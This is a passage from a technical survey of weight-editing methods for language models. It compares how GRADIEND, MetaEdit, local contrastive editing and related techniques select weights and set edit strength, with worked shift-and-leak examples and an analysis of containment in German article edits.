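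The researchers then selected single weights in two ways. Mask-based selection takes the weights that survived in only one of the two shrunken models. Value-based selection takes weights that survived in both and keeps the k whose values differ most. One of the models is the target, which the researchers edit, and the other is the reference. For the selected weights, the main edit is:

- new value = target value + α × (reference value − target value)

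With α = 1, the edit sets each selected weight to its reference value. A value between 0 and 1 moves the weight part of the way, α = 2 moves it past the reference, and α = −2 moves it in the opposite direction. The researchers also tried setting the selected weights to zero. With mask-based selection, they could instead apply the reference model's pattern of removed weights to the target.

This approach has the advantage of comparing the outcomes of training, whereas a gradient describes only the immediate effect of a small change. The two collections are identical apart from the swapped words, so differences between the models should come mainly from the stereotypes. Both selection methods found weights in similar places, mostly in the last layers and in the matrices that combine the output of attention, the mechanism that passes information between words. This approach also had to select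 single weights, because when the researchers removed whole attention heads, the parallel parts of that mechanism, the two models lost the same heads, leaving no difference to select.

Mask-based selection always picked less than 0.5% of the weights, and editing those was enough to change the measured bias. With value-based selection, the effect kept growing until the edit covered 20% to 40% of the weights. Mask-based selection may have picked some weights by chance. Lutz and colleagues call the pattern of surviving weights stable because different random seeds gave patterns with a similarity above 0.98, where 1 means identical. But two runs could still disagree on up to 2% of the weights that either run keeps, which could be more than the difference between the two opposed models.

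The procedure takes a lot of compute because it fine-tunes two models repeatedly, and the researchers give this as one reason for testing only BERT. They also edit a model that they had already fine-tuned and shrunk, so anyone who wants to change an existing model while leaving 99.5% of its weights untouched would need a different starting point.

### Ranking with a model that describes updates

MetaEdit needs only a description of the desired behaviour, not contrasting examples of it. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) fine-tuned many temporary copies of the language model Qwen3-14B, each on a single fact or behaviour, and saved the weight changes. They then trained another copy, the Reader, so that when they added a saved change to its weights, it could state in words what that change had taught. In some training examples they added an empty change or random noise instead, and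 the Reader learned to report that there was nothing to describe.

To make an edit, the researchers write a sentence in which the Reader reports having learned the desired behaviour. They compute the gradient of the Reader's loss on that sentence. The Reader began as a copy of Qwen3-14B, so each of its weights has a counterpart in the original model, and they can apply the gradient to those counterparts.

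The unit is a matrix row, here meaning all the weights that produce one output number. For their function-calling experiment, the researchers ranked 2,088,960 rows by this score:

- score = P(target) × [1 − the larger of P(no change) and P(random change)]

P is the percentile of the row's gradient length among all rows. The researchers compute it for the target sentence and for two control sentences, one for the empty change and one for the random change. A row at the 99th percentile for the target and the 90th for a control scores 0.99 × 0.10, or about 0.10. A row at the 80th percentile for the target and the 30th for the controls scores 0.80 × 0.70, or 0.56. The discount removes rows whose gradients are long for any sentence of this kind, which ranking by gradient length alone would keep.

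Chen and colleagues selected the top 2,089 rows, 0.1% of the total, and subtracted 0.35 times the gradient from them. They tested the edited model on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures how well a model uses software tools. The overall score rose from 41.69% to 44.60%. Most categories improved only slightly. Agentic tasks improved the most, from 15.93% to 22.30%.

Part of the gain did not depend on a precise description. A vaguer sentence, only about being better at using tools, raised the overall score to 43.68%. Putting the detailed description in the model's instructions raised it to 42.75%. The experiment supports the procedure as a whole, not the choice of rows alone, because the Reader's gradient determines both which rows change and how they change.

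Most of the work comes before the first edit. The researchers prepared 17,184 facts and behaviours, fine-tuned the model separately on each, and then trained all 14 billion weights of the Reader on eight graphics processors. After that, each new behaviour requires only a few gradients. The Reader is unreliable at describing changes. Given 100 attempts at each unfamiliar change, it produced at least one correct description for 2% of facts and 16% of behaviours. The function-calling result suggests that its gradients may still contain useful information, but no direct evidence shows that they would identify something as specific as a gender-case cell.

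### Shift and leak

How selection affects containment follows from a short calculation. Suppose the aim is to make "die" more likely relative to "der" in the masculine nominative. The log-odds are the logarithm of P(die)/P(der), and their gradient g is the gradient difference. Now suppose an edit adds αg to the weights in a chosen set S and leaves the rest alone. For a small edit, each weight changes the log-odds by its gradient times the amount it moves, and these contributions add up:

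- shift in the target log-odds = α × (sum of g² over S)
- leak into another contrast = α × (sum of g × g′ over S)

Here g′ is the gradient of the other contrast's log-odds, for example "die" against "der" in the feminine dative. The leak is a first-order estimate of the spillover, and it depends only on weights that affect both contrasts.

In an invented example, a model has six weights, with g = (4, 3, 1, 1, 0, 0) and g′ = (0, 3, 0, 1, 4, 1).

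| Weights changed | Shift | Leak | Leak per unit of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 27α | 10α | 0.37 |
| 1 and 2, the two largest in g | 25α | 9α | 0.36 |
| 1 and 3 | 17α | 0 | 0 |

Choosing the two weights with the largest gradients keeps almost the whole shift. No other pair could keep more, because the shift is a sum of squares, and this is the best argument for ranking by gradient size. But the leak barely shrinks, because weight 2 affects both contrasts equally. Weight 3 contributes much less to the shift but does not affect the other contrast. Editing weights 1 and 3 can match the dense edit's shift with a step size about 1.6 times as large, with no leak to first order.

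A sparse edit can have worse containment than a dense one. With g = (2, 2) and g′ = (1, −1), changing both weights gives a shift of 8α and a leak of zero, because the two weights' contributions to the leak cancel. Changing only the first weight gives a shift of 4α and a leak of 2α. Removing weights from an edit helps only if those weights add more to the leak than they cancel.

It also matters whether a method selects single weights or whole rows or vectors. Suppose the six weights form three rows of two: 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. A rule that selects whole rows cannot combine weights 1 and 3 without also including 2 and 4, so every row that produces a shift also produces a leak. Rows and vectors are easier to store and compare than single weights, but selecting them may mean changing weights that other predictions use.

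Containment also doesn't require sparsity. An editor could edit all six weights after subtracting from g its component along g′, which here is 10/27 of g′. The resulting edit has no leak and produces a shift of about 23α, more than the edit to weights 1 and 3. It changes every weight, including 5 and 6, which g alone would leave untouched. A sparse edit therefore needs another justification, such as storage, ease of inspection, or evidence that it behaves better when the first-order calculation fails.

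None of the five selection rules calculates g × g′. Ranking by size uses only g, and so, essentially, does GRADIEND's early pruning. PCGU compares two gradients, but they belong to the two words of a single contrast, so a low similarity is no evidence about a neighbouring contrast. Local contrastive editing also compares opposite versions of one property. MetaEdit's discount comes closest, because it penalises rows that also respond to something else. But its controls are two general statements, and a test of German articles would need the gradients of the other gender-case cells.

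A related criticism comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model without harming its other abilities. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, argue that existing rankings mix the parts of a model that hold the unwanted knowledge with parts that other abilities need. Their method first finds two circuits, the smallest subnetworks that reproduce the model's behaviour on the text to forget and on the text to retain. It then expresses both circuits as logical formulas and uses a solver to look for an assignment that disables one while preserving the other. Neurons fall into three groups:

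- forget neurons, which the method trains only to remove the knowledge
- retain neurons, which it leaves alone
- conflict neurons, which both circuits need and which it trains on both goals at once

In the six-weight example, weights 1 and 3 would correspond to forget neurons, 5 and 6 to retain neurons, and 2 and 4 to conflict neurons. Conflict neurons matter for German because "der" fills three cells. If the model handles "der" mostly through shared weights, it may have too few separate weights to produce a useful shift, and no selection rule could then give both a strong effect and good containment.

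The calculation holds only for small edits and describes a single step along g, whereas Syed's method and PCGU take many steps and recompute the gradient each time. In Syed's results, the effects of the edits clearly did not add up. Changing only the 888 weights attached to the four constant inputs let the model finish its reasoning on about 60 of 500 problems, and changing only the other 510 weights let it finish on about 65. Changing both sets let it finish on about 342. Finishing an answer is all-or-nothing and may have a threshold, so it need not behave like log-odds. Even so, an edit large enough to be useful may have effects, wanted or unwanted, that a sum over individual weights does not predict.

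## Computing the update and setting its strength

After choosing which weights to edit, an editor must determine the direction and size of each change. GRADIEND learns the direction from many gradients, and the editor then sets the size mainly through one number, the step size α. The GRADIEND results below come from dense updates unless described as pruned. Pruning applies the same calculation to fewer weights.

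### From a gradient to an update

Let n be the number of weights that GRADIEND covers. Its encoder compresses a gradient with n entries into a single number, h, and its decoder expands h into n entries again:

- h = tanh(W_e · gradient + b_e)
- dec(h) = h × W_d + b_d

W_e, W_d and b_d are each a list of n numbers and b_e is a single number, so GRADIEND has 3n + 1 parameters. The dot means multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of W_e and adding up the results. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

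Training minimises the squared error, the sum of (decoder output − gradient difference)² over all n weights. Suppose a model has two weights, the input gradient is (3, −1), W_e is (0.5, −0.2) and b_e is 0. The encoder's weighted sum is 1.7, so h is about 0.94. If W_d is (3, 0) and b_d is (1, 1), the decoder output is about (3.8, 1). If the gradient difference is (4, 1), the squared error is about 0.04.

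After training, the editor no longer needs the encoder. The editor picks a value of h and makes the edit:

- new weights = W + α × dec(h)

The direction of each edit depends on the order of subtraction in the gradient difference, which is factual minus alternative. If h is positive for sentences whose factual target is "der" and negative for those whose factual target is "die", then with a positive α, dec(+1) makes "die" more likely and dec(−1) makes "der" more likely. In the English experiments, h is positive for "she", so dec(+1) moves the model towards "he". A negative α reverses the direction of each edit.

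### What the decoder learns

If we hold the values of h fixed, the decoder is an ordinary straight-line fit, carried out separately for each weight. Least squares gives:

- W_d = covariance of h with the gradient difference ÷ variance of h
- b_d = average gradient difference − average h × W_d

Suppose half of the training examples have h = +1 and the other half have h = −1. Let m₊ and m₋ be the average gradient differences of the two classes. The average of h is 0 and its variance is 1, so the solution becomes:

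- W_d = (m₊ − m₋) ÷ 2
- b_d = (m₊ + m₋) ÷ 2

Therefore, dec(+1) is exactly m₊ and dec(−1) is exactly m₋. In this ideal case, the edit from "der" to "die" adds the average gradient difference of the "der" sentences to the weights. This average can be computed without training a network. This fits Drechsel and Herbold's later comparison of weight edits with steering, in which averaged gradients had the largest effects. Actual training only approximates the ideal solution, because it stops after a limited number of steps and includes weight decay, which pulls the parameters slightly towards zero.

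In the two-weight example, m₊ is (4, 1) and m₋ is (−2, 1), so W_d is (3, 0) and b_d is (1, 1). The first weight appears mainly in W_d because raising it favours "die" in both classes. The second appears only in b_d because raising it makes the wrong article more likely in both classes. W_d therefore represents the contrast between the two words, while b_d weakens the link between context and the correct word.

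Identity pairs give ten of the twelve gender-case cells a gradient difference of zero. If h is also zero for those ten cells, W_d is still (m₊ − m₋) ÷ 2, and b_d shrinks to a sixth of its former size. In that case, the identity pairs do not remove from W_d any weights that those cells also use.

### What a single direction can express

A GRADIEND edit adds the same values to the weights regardless of the input text. It can still affect some sentences more than others, because the weights act on different activations in each sentence. If a model used separate weights for the masculine nominative, an edit along a single direction could change only that combination of gender and case.

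Averaging can weaken the edit when different sentences depend on different weights. Suppose half of the masculine nouns have a gradient difference of (4, 0) and the other half (0, 4). The average is (2, 2), which gives each noun half the shift that its own gradient would give at the same α. If the differences were (4, 0) and (−4, 0), the average would be zero and the edit would do nothing. Either pattern could arise if the model memorised the gender of each noun separately.

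Drechsel and colleagues acknowledge that their edits mainly reveal mechanisms that fit one coherent, scalable direction and may miss highly context-specific ones. One direction also covers only one contrast, so an edit for the contrast between Black and White terms does not target Asian terms. Drechsel and Herbold suggest replacing h with several numbers, which would allow several directions at once.

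### Training and failed runs

For most models, each training step uses a gradient from 32 sentences of the same class. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the language model for the input, and another of each for the target. The English gender experiments ran for 23,653 steps and took from 3.5 hours for DistilBERT, a small masked-word model, to 24 hours for the largest model. The German experiments ran for 5,000 steps and took one to three hours per run.

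By default, the software library PyTorch would draw the decoder's initial values from between −1 and 1, a range far larger than typical gradient entries. Drechsel and Herbold instead used the range ±1/√n, which is ±0.0001 for 100 million weights, and found that this improved the results.

Some runs fail because the encoder gives both classes the same value, either +1 or −1. The variance of h is then zero, so the fit contains no information about how the classes differ. The first few training steps determine whether this happens. It happened most often with RoBERTa, another masked-word model, but also in one of three BERT-base runs. The researchers therefore trained three versions for each gender and German contrast and kept the one whose h best matched the correct class on validation data. For race and religion, they trained only one version.

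This selection tests the encoder, but the decoder produces the edit, so a version that classifies gradients well could still contain a poor direction for editing.

### Does the encoder find the concept?

Drechsel and Herbold measured the correlation between h and the expected label, which is 1 when the two rise together in a straight line. Their first test used only the two trained classes, labelled +1 and −1. Their second test added neutral text, labelled 0, in which the hidden word was unrelated to the concept. For race and religion, the second test also included words from other groups. The table gives averages over seven models.

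| Contrast | Trained classes only | Wider test |
|---|---|---|
| Female / male | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Asian / Black | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Asian / White | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Black / White | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Christian / Jewish | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Christian / Muslim | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Jewish / Muslim | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Separating the trained classes is a fairly easy test, because the gradient depends directly on the target word. An encoder could pass it by recognising the gradient for "she" without capturing anything broader about gender. Neutral text is a better test, because the English encoders were trained without any. The h values for neutral text mostly clustered near zero, though less tightly in some models. For gender, the wider correlation was 0.98 for GPT-2 but only 0.66 for BERT-large.

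The researchers trained the encoder on "she" and "he", then tested it on new pairs such as "woman" and "man" or "daughter" and "son" in Wikipedia texts. The two BERT models and DistilBERT separated these pairs too, although they placed more examples near zero. RoBERTa seemed to have learned a narrow distinction between "she" and "he". The next-word models, GPT-2 and two versions of LLaMA, showed a weaker separation, which is unsurprising because they see only the text before the hidden word.

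In their package paper, Drechsel and Herbold ran a similar test for sentiment. They took tweets containing any of 20 common adjectives, ten positive and ten negative, and split the data by word so the encoder never trained on the test words. The encoder separated the training words clearly and the held-out words less clearly. It gave "late", "sick" and "tired" less negative values than other negative words. A 60/20/20 split of 20 words leaves only about four for testing, so the result suggests some generalisation but cannot show how far it extends.

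### Searching for the strength in English

To find a suitable edit, Drechsel and Herbold tried each of 15 values of h with each of 16 values of α, producing 240 edited versions of each model for each contrast. Some values of h were as extreme as −10 or 10. The encoder cannot produce values this extreme, but the decoder accepts any number.

The results are nearly the same when h and α both change sign, because the two edits, α × dec(h) and −α × dec(−h), differ only by 2αb_d. The symmetry is weakest when α is large, or when h is so close to zero that b_d makes up most of the edit.

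For gender, the researchers tested each edited model on 500 sentences such as "My friend, [NAME], loves taking care of babies". They added up the probabilities of women's names and men's names separately, splitting the probability of each shared name according to how often women and men have it. They also computed the LMS on neutral text. For masked-word models, the LMS is the share of hidden words that the model predicts correctly. For next-word models, it is 1 ÷ (1 + perplexity), where perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses among.

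They then picked the edit with the highest balanced bias score:

- score = LMS × average over sentences of (1 − |P(A) − P(B)|) × (P(A) + P(B))

P(A) and P(B) are the total probabilities of the two classes. A sentence with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 contributes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. One with 0.05 and 0.05 is perfectly balanced but contributes only 0.10, so the score does not favour an edit that merely suppresses both classes. These are the chosen settings for gender:

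| Model | h | α | P(female) | P(male) | LMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0 | 0.01 | 0.41 → 0.42 | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.496 → 0.491 |
| BERT-large | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.43 → 0.46 | 0.53 → 0.43 | 0.511 → 0.486 |
| DistilBERT | −1 | 0.0005 | 0.31 → 0.36 | 0.36 → 0.32 | 0.392 → 0.386 |
| RoBERTa | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.56 → 0.40 | 0.40 → 0.50 | 0.573 → 0.560 |
| GPT-2 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.03 → 0.17 | 0.09 → 0.13 | 0.107 → 0.106 |
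| LLaMA | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.11 → 0.11 | 0.16 → 0.17 | 0.095 → 0.104 |
| LLaMA-Instruct | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.40 → 0.15 | 0.40 → 0.59 | 0.073 → 0.086 |

The step sizes differ by a factor of 1,000, so α values cannot be compared directly across models. For BERT-base, the best h was zero, so the edit consisted only of b_d. This agrees with the least-squares calculation, where b_d weakens the link between a name and its pronoun without favouring either gender. In DistilBERT, however, subtracting 0.05 × b_d favoured men's names, raising their probability from 0.36 to 0.60 and cutting that of women's names from 0.31 to 0.04.

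Selecting edits by this score can also favour ones that look odd by other measures. LLaMA-Instruct was balanced on average before the edit and strongly favoured men's names afterwards, yet its score rose from 0.021 to 0.035. This was partly because the LMS rose and partly because the score measures the gap within each sentence. The original model evidently favoured women's names in some sentences and men's names in others, and these gaps cancel out in the overall averages but not in the score.

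When both probabilities are small, the balance term is close to 1 whatever their ratio, so the score mostly measures their total. In GPT-2, the total rose from 0.12 to 0.30, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The problem is worse for race and religion, where many of the probabilities are below 0.001. For all 42 chosen race and religion edits, the paper also lists the same probabilities before and after the edit. This is probably a reporting error, and the figures cannot be used to measure how far those edits changed the model.

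Pushing a model towards one gender was much easier than balancing it. In BERT-base, subtracting 0.01 × dec(+1) raised the probability of women's names from 0.41 to 0.95, while the LMS fell only from 0.496 to 0.490.

### The 99% rule in the German study

The balanced bias score allows an edit to lose some general ability if it gains enough balance. BERT-large lost about 5% of its LMS this way. Drechsel and colleagues instead set a fixed limit:

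1. Set h to +1 or −1, depending on the desired direction.
2. Try a list of positive values of α.
3. Keep those that preserve at least 99% of the original LMS. For next-word models, perplexity may rise to at most 1/0.99 of its original value.
4. Among these, choose the α that gives the new article the highest average probability in the sentences where the edit should work.

The last step matters because a larger α does not always have a larger effect. In GermanBERT, increasing α for the edit from "der" to "die" in the feminine dative raised the probability of "die" only up to a point. Drechsel and Herbold's package uses a simpler default, the largest α that passes the LMS test. This gives the strongest shift only if the probability is still rising at that α, so an editor should check how the probability changes with α.

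The 99% rule usually produces small changes. In GermanBERT, the chosen edit from "der" to "die" in the masculine nominative raised the probability of "die" by 0.04 percentage points. In ModernGBERT, a larger German model, the corresponding edit raised it by 10.7 points. The rule sets the same limit on damage for every edit but lets the size of the effect vary, so comparisons of spillover between edits have to account for how much each one changed the probability of its target.

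### Other ways to write the edit

Training the chosen weights directly lets each one move by a different amount. Syed used AdamW, a common training algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight. Training ran for 361 steps, with the gradient recomputed at each step. It took between two and nine minutes on one graphics processor, and 50 examples were enough, although the task and model differ from the GRADIEND studies. Recomputing the gradient keeps it accurate as the weights change, whereas GRADIEND's direction comes entirely from the unedited model. However, the result depends more on the path of training and is harder to describe as a single concept.

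An editor can also be trained to avoid unwanted changes. *BiasEdit* (2025) trains its editor with two losses. The first makes the model treat stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences more alike, and the second, a retention loss, penalises changes to the probabilities of meaningless alternatives. An LMS limit, by contrast, only rejects harmful edits after the editor has computed them. For German articles, a similar retention loss could penalise changes in the other gender-case cells.

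Lutz and colleagues interpolated towards a reference model. The step size in this method is easy to interpret because a value of 1 gives the reference model's weights, whereas GRADIEND's α has no such endpoint. However, interpolation needs a reference model that already behaves as intended, and changing only some weights may not transfer that behaviour.

The strength of a trained edit can be set as a fraction of its full size. Syed scaled a finished edit of 139,750 weights to half strength, which places each weight midway between its original and trained values. On 500 mathematics problems with a long token limit, the model finished and correctly solved 45.6% with the full edit and 46.7% with the half-strength edit. Syed also combined this edit with a separate one that the AI model GPT-6 Astra had written without gradients, which scored 52.1% alone. Adding Syed's edit at full strength lowered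 the score to 49.7%, while adding it at half strength raised it to 62.2% and at quarter strength to 59.8%. The best strength depends on what else has changed in the model, so an editor who combines two edits should search for it again.

Rounding can erase small weight changes. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with widely spaced values. Near 0.05, neighbouring values are about 0.00024 apart, so a change smaller than about 0.00012 can disappear when the software saves the model. In Syed's largest edit, 978 of the 139,750 chosen weights ended up unchanged. A dense update with a very small α could lose far more of its changes and become partly sparse by accident.

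### Calibrating the number of edited units

An editor can also choose the number of edited weights in much the same way as α. In *SWEET*, for example, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited reasoning models to make them ignore irrelevant statements in mathematics problems. They ranked attention heads and neurons using activations rather than gradients, then removed the component along an unwanted direction from each selected unit's output weights. This operation has no step size, so the number of units largely determines the strength of the edit.

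The researchers calibrated that number on 100 problems, each with and without an irrelevant statement:

1. They tried seven shares of the units, from 0.01% to 100% for neurons and from 0.25% to 100% for heads.
2. They scored each share by the average of the accuracies on the original and altered problems. An edit could not score well merely by making the original problems harder.
3. For each of five models, they measured how far each share fell below that model's best score.
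4. They chose the share with the smallest average shortfall and used it for every model.

Among neurons that contributed to the unwanted direction, editing 25% worked best, with an average shortfall of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.2 points at 0.01% and 2.3 points at 100%. Among contributing heads, 25% and 100% tied, and the researchers used 100%. Even with this restriction to contributing units, the edits were far from sparse. On separate test problems, average accuracy rose from 53.7% to 65.5% when the problems included irrelevant statements and from 65.2% to 67.2% when they did not.

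A shared setting can work poorly for an individual model. In Qwen3-4B, editing 5% of the heads gave a calibration score of 91.0%, while editing all of them gave 86.0%. With only 100 problems per condition, some of this difference could be due to chance. The calibration problems also included some that Fu and colleagues had used to find the unwanted directions, although they excluded both sets of problems from the final test.

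The same approach would suit German articles. An editor could vary the number of weights and α together on validation sentences, since an edit to fewer weights usually needs a larger step. The score should combine the shift in the target cell with the changes in the other eleven cells. The final measurement should use sentences outside the validation set.

### Signs of a bad setting

A drop in the probability of both target words is a warning sign. Suppose "der" falls from 0.90 to 0.02 and "die" from 0.05 to 0.04. The model has moved almost all of its probability to other words, but the edit looks successful when judged by the ratio alone, because "die" is now twice as likely as "der". Editors should therefore report both probabilities as well as their ratio or difference.

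A falling LMS indicates broader damage. When Drechsel and Herbold pushed DistilBERT towards women's names, the probability of those names rose from 0.31 to 0.72, but the LMS fell by about 11%. That edit would not have qualified under the German study's rule. Part of such a shift may come from general disruption, so a smaller α would give a clearer test of the concept.

If results jump between neighbouring grid points, as they did for pruned GRADIEND edits, the search may be too coarse or the edit unstable. The German settings also vary sharply between related contrasts. For ModernGBERT, Drechsel and colleagues chose an α of 0.2 for two of the edits from "der" to "die" and 0.001 for a third, which contrasts the feminine accusative with the feminine genitive. The first two edits raised the probability of "die" in their target cells by 10.7 and 13.7 percentage points, while the third had an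 effect that rounds to zero. Testing more values between 0.001 and 0.2, with several random seeds, would help show whether that direction is ineffective or the search missed a useful strength.

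## Testing containment on German articles

Identity pairs train GRADIEND to produce no update for ten of the twelve gender-case cells, but they do not guarantee that the edited model's predictions in those cells stay the same. Drechsel and colleagues checked this by applying their edits to language models and measuring the article probabilities in all twelve cells. The experiment tests whether an edit aimed at one cell affects only that cell, but because the edits are dense, it does not test whether changing fewer weights would help.

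### Six models and 19 contrasts

The researchers used four German models and two multilingual ones. GermanGPT-2 and LLaMA predict the next word and needed the added article classifier, while the other four predict masked words.

| Model | Weights | Languages | Correlation between h and the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 109 million | German | 0.91–0.98 |
| GermanGPT-2 | 124 million | German | 0.51–0.71 |
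| EuroBERT | 212 million | multilingual | 0.51–0.73 |
| GBERT | 336 million | German | 0.95–0.99 |
| ModernGBERT | 1.06 billion | German | 0.81–0.95 |
| LLaMA | 3.21 billion | multilingual | 0.51–0.67 |

For each model, they trained one GRADIEND network per contrast, which gives one edit in each direction. The 19 contrasts involve only seven pairs of words, so the same pair can appear in several grammatical settings. For example, "der" and "die" differ by gender in the nominative (masculine against feminine) and by case with feminine nouns (dative or genitive against nominative or accusative). If a model represents gender and case separately from word forms, edits for these contrasts should have different effects, even though they all swap the same two words.

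### What GRADIEND's single number separates

The correlations in the table compare h with a label of +1 for one contrasted cell, −1 for the other and 0 for the ten identity pairs. Each range covers all 19 contrasts. The three German masked-word models have the correlations closest to 1. The other three score lower largely because h differs from zero on their identity pairs, but all six models place the two contrasted cells on opposite sides of zero. Two contrasts have identical correlations in every model, so one set of values is probably a copying error.

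Drechsel and colleagues then gave each encoder a gradient from a cell outside its contrast. For example, they gave an encoder trained on the masculine and feminine nominative gradients from feminine dative sentences, with "die" as the alternative to "der". In the masked-word models, the encoders often gave these gradients the same sign as masculine nominative ones. The researchers take this to suggest that the encoder does not distinguish the cells well.

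This is weak evidence about how the language model handles grammar, because training did not require the encoder to distinguish these cells. During training, feminine dative sentences had "der" as both targets, so their gradients were close to zero. In the test, the alternative target was "die", and the backward calculation started from nearly the same numbers as in the masculine nominative. An encoder can succeed in training by recognising the target word. It would then treat both cells alike even if the language model kept them entirely separate.

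### Three patterns an edit could produce

The edited models provide more direct evidence. Drechsel and colleagues distinguish three patterns:

- **Local rule:** the edit changes only the cell it targets.
- **Generalised rule:** the change spreads along grammatical lines, for instance to other cases of the same gender.
- **Spillover:** the same swap of words appears in grammatically unrelated cells that use the same article.

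"Word-form spillover" is a more exact name for the last pattern, since a change that spreads along grammatical lines is also unintended. Applied to the edit from "der" to "die" in the masculine nominative, the three patterns lead to these predictions:

| Cell | Correct article | Local rule | Generalised rule | Word-form spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine nominative | der | die rises, der falls | die rises, der falls | die rises, der falls |
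| Masculine accusative | den | no change | die rises, den falls | no change |
| Masculine dative | dem | no change | der rises, dem falls | no change |
| Masculine genitive | des | no change | der rises, des falls | no change |
| Feminine nominative and accusative | die | no change | die holds or rises | no change |
| Feminine dative and genitive | der | no change | der holds or rises | die rises, der falls |
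| Neuter, all four cases | das, das, dem, des | no change | no change, unless the edit favours feminine forms in general | no change |

The feminine dative and genitive are the most useful cells because "der" is the correct article there. Its probability should not fall if the edit makes the model treat nouns as feminine, but it should fall if the edit acts on the word "der" itself.

None of the patterns alone fits the results. The local rule fails because the edit had statistically significant effects in every cell. In GermanBERT, about three quarters of the 72 combinations of cell and article changed significantly, though only by around a tenth of a percentage point or less. The generalised rule matches some of the changes, but "der" became less likely in the feminine dative and genitive in every model except LLaMA, as word-form spillover predicts. Drechsel and colleagues call this change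 an "increase" at one point, but their argument only works if it is a decrease.

They also found that cells with the same article and the same case tend to change together. The reverse edit, from "die" to "der", made "des" more likely in the masculine genitive, which fits a general shift towards masculine forms. It also made "des" more likely in the neuter genitive, which the researchers describe as another kind of spillover. But a rule could produce the same result, because masculine and neuter nouns take the same articles in the dative and genitive. A compact grammar would only need to distinguish feminine nouns from all others in those cases.

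Overall, the researchers conclude that the edits produce a mixture of grammatical generalisation and effects tied to the word form.

### How far the probabilities moved

The paper reports seven edits to GermanBERT that replace "der" with another article. The table gives the percentage-point rise in the new article's probability, with the effect size in brackets. Bold marks the target cell.

| Edit | Masculine nominative | Feminine dative | Feminine genitive | Neutral text |
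|---|---|---|---|---|
| der → die, masculine to feminine (nominative) | **0.04 (0.30)** | 0.01 (0.16) | 0.00 (0.12) | 0.05 (0.01) |
| der → die, dative to accusative (feminine) | 0.05 (0.25) | **0.33 (0.24)** | 0.04 (0.16) | 0.09 (0.02) |
| der → die, genitive to accusative (feminine) | 0.66 (0.32) | 1.40 (0.37) | **1.85 (0.47)** | 0.18 (0.03) |
| der → dem, nominative to dative (masculine) | **0.04 (0.16)** | 0.02 (0.13) | 0.00 (0.08) | 0.02 (0.01) |
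| der → dem, feminine to neuter (dative) | 0.00 (0.11) | **0.01 (0.17)** | 0.00 (0.08) | 0.03 (0.02) |
| der → des, nominative to genitive (masculine) | **0.14 (0.15)** | 0.02 (0.04) | 0.28 (0.35) | 0.01 (0.01) |
| der → des, feminine to neuter (genitive) | 0.25 (0.12) | 0.08 (0.07) | **3.70 (0.55)** | 0.07 (0.05) |

The effect size is Cohen's d, the change in the mean divided by the standard deviation across sentences. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. All 21 changes in the three "der" cells are significant at the 0.001 level, but each test set contains thousands of sentences, so even a tiny consistent change can be significant.

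Across all six models, 29 of the 42 reported edits raised the new article's probability in the target cell by less than one percentage point. Drechsel and colleagues attribute these small increases to their rule that an edit must preserve at least 99% of the original LMS. They add that such small changes make the practical effect harder to judge and may understate how far stronger edits would spread.

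ModernGBERT is a partial exception, since several of its edits passed the same limit with much larger shifts. For the nominative edit from "der" to "die", the models compare as follows:

| Model | Masculine nominative (target) | Feminine dative | Feminine genitive | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 0.04 (0.30) | 0.01 (0.16) | 0.00 (0.12) | 0.05 (0.01) |
| GBERT | 0.13 (0.27) | 0.02 (0.14) | 0.01 (0.11) | −0.02 (0.00) |
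| ModernGBERT | 10.67 (0.69) | 7.28 (0.52) | 3.09 (0.38) | 1.26 (0.14) |
| EuroBERT | 7.36 (0.60) | 0.48 (0.21) | 0.25 (0.11) | 0.01 (0.01) |
| GermanGPT-2 | 0.31 (0.08) | 0.25 (0.08) | 0.15 (0.05) | 0.00 (−0.03) |
| LLaMA | 0.03 (0.10) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.00 (0.04) | 0.00 (0.12) |

In ModernGBERT, "die" gained about two thirds as much probability in the feminine dative as in the target cell, so spillover is not limited to tiny shifts. EuroBERT had a target shift of similar size, but "die" gained only 0.48 points in the feminine dative, so a dense update does not always spill over this much.

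These comparisons have a complication, because the same push can change a probability by very different amounts depending on where it starts. For a small edit:

- change in probability ≈ p × (1 − p) × change in log-odds

Here p is the starting probability. GermanBERT's edit from "der" to "des" in the masculine nominative raised "des" by 0.14 points in its target cell, but by 0.28 points in the feminine genitive and 0.02 points in the feminine dative. Since "des" is a genitive article, the edit appears to respond to case.

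An edit that raises the log-odds of "des" equally in every context could give the same result. Suppose "des" starts at 0.1% in feminine dative sentences and at 2% in feminine genitive ones, where the context already suggests a genitive. Raising the log-odds by 0.1 in both adds about 0.01 points in the dative and 0.20 points in the genitive. The size of a change in probability therefore cannot show whether an edit is sensitive to grammar. The direction of the change is more informative, and reporting log-odds for each cell would remove much of the problem.

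### What the neutral text measures

The nominative edit in GermanBERT raised the probability of "die" by 0.04 points in its target cell and by 0.05 points on neutral text, which contains no articles. But the effect size was far larger in the target cell, at 0.30 compared with 0.01 on neutral text.

The two measures disagree because the probability of "die" varies much more between sentences in neutral text than between masculine nominative sentences. Dividing the change by the effect size gives a standard deviation of about 0.13 points for masculine nominative sentences. For neutral text, the standard deviation can only be narrowed to roughly 3 to 11 points because the figures are rounded. GermanBERT gives "die" almost no probability in nearly all masculine nominative sentences, so a tiny rise is large relative to the usual variation there, while the same rise in neutral text is small relative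 to the differences between sentences.

It is also unclear which predictions the neutral figure covers. In their appendix, Drechsel and colleagues define the change in probability for a gap where an article stood. The neutral sentences contain no articles, so the gaps must have held other words, which the researchers don't specify. The wide variation would make sense if they hid ordinary words, since "die" fits some of those gaps much better than others. The documentation for the later software doesn't resolve this, as aieng-lab uses neutral text there to compute the LMS and takes article probabilities from sentences with a known target.

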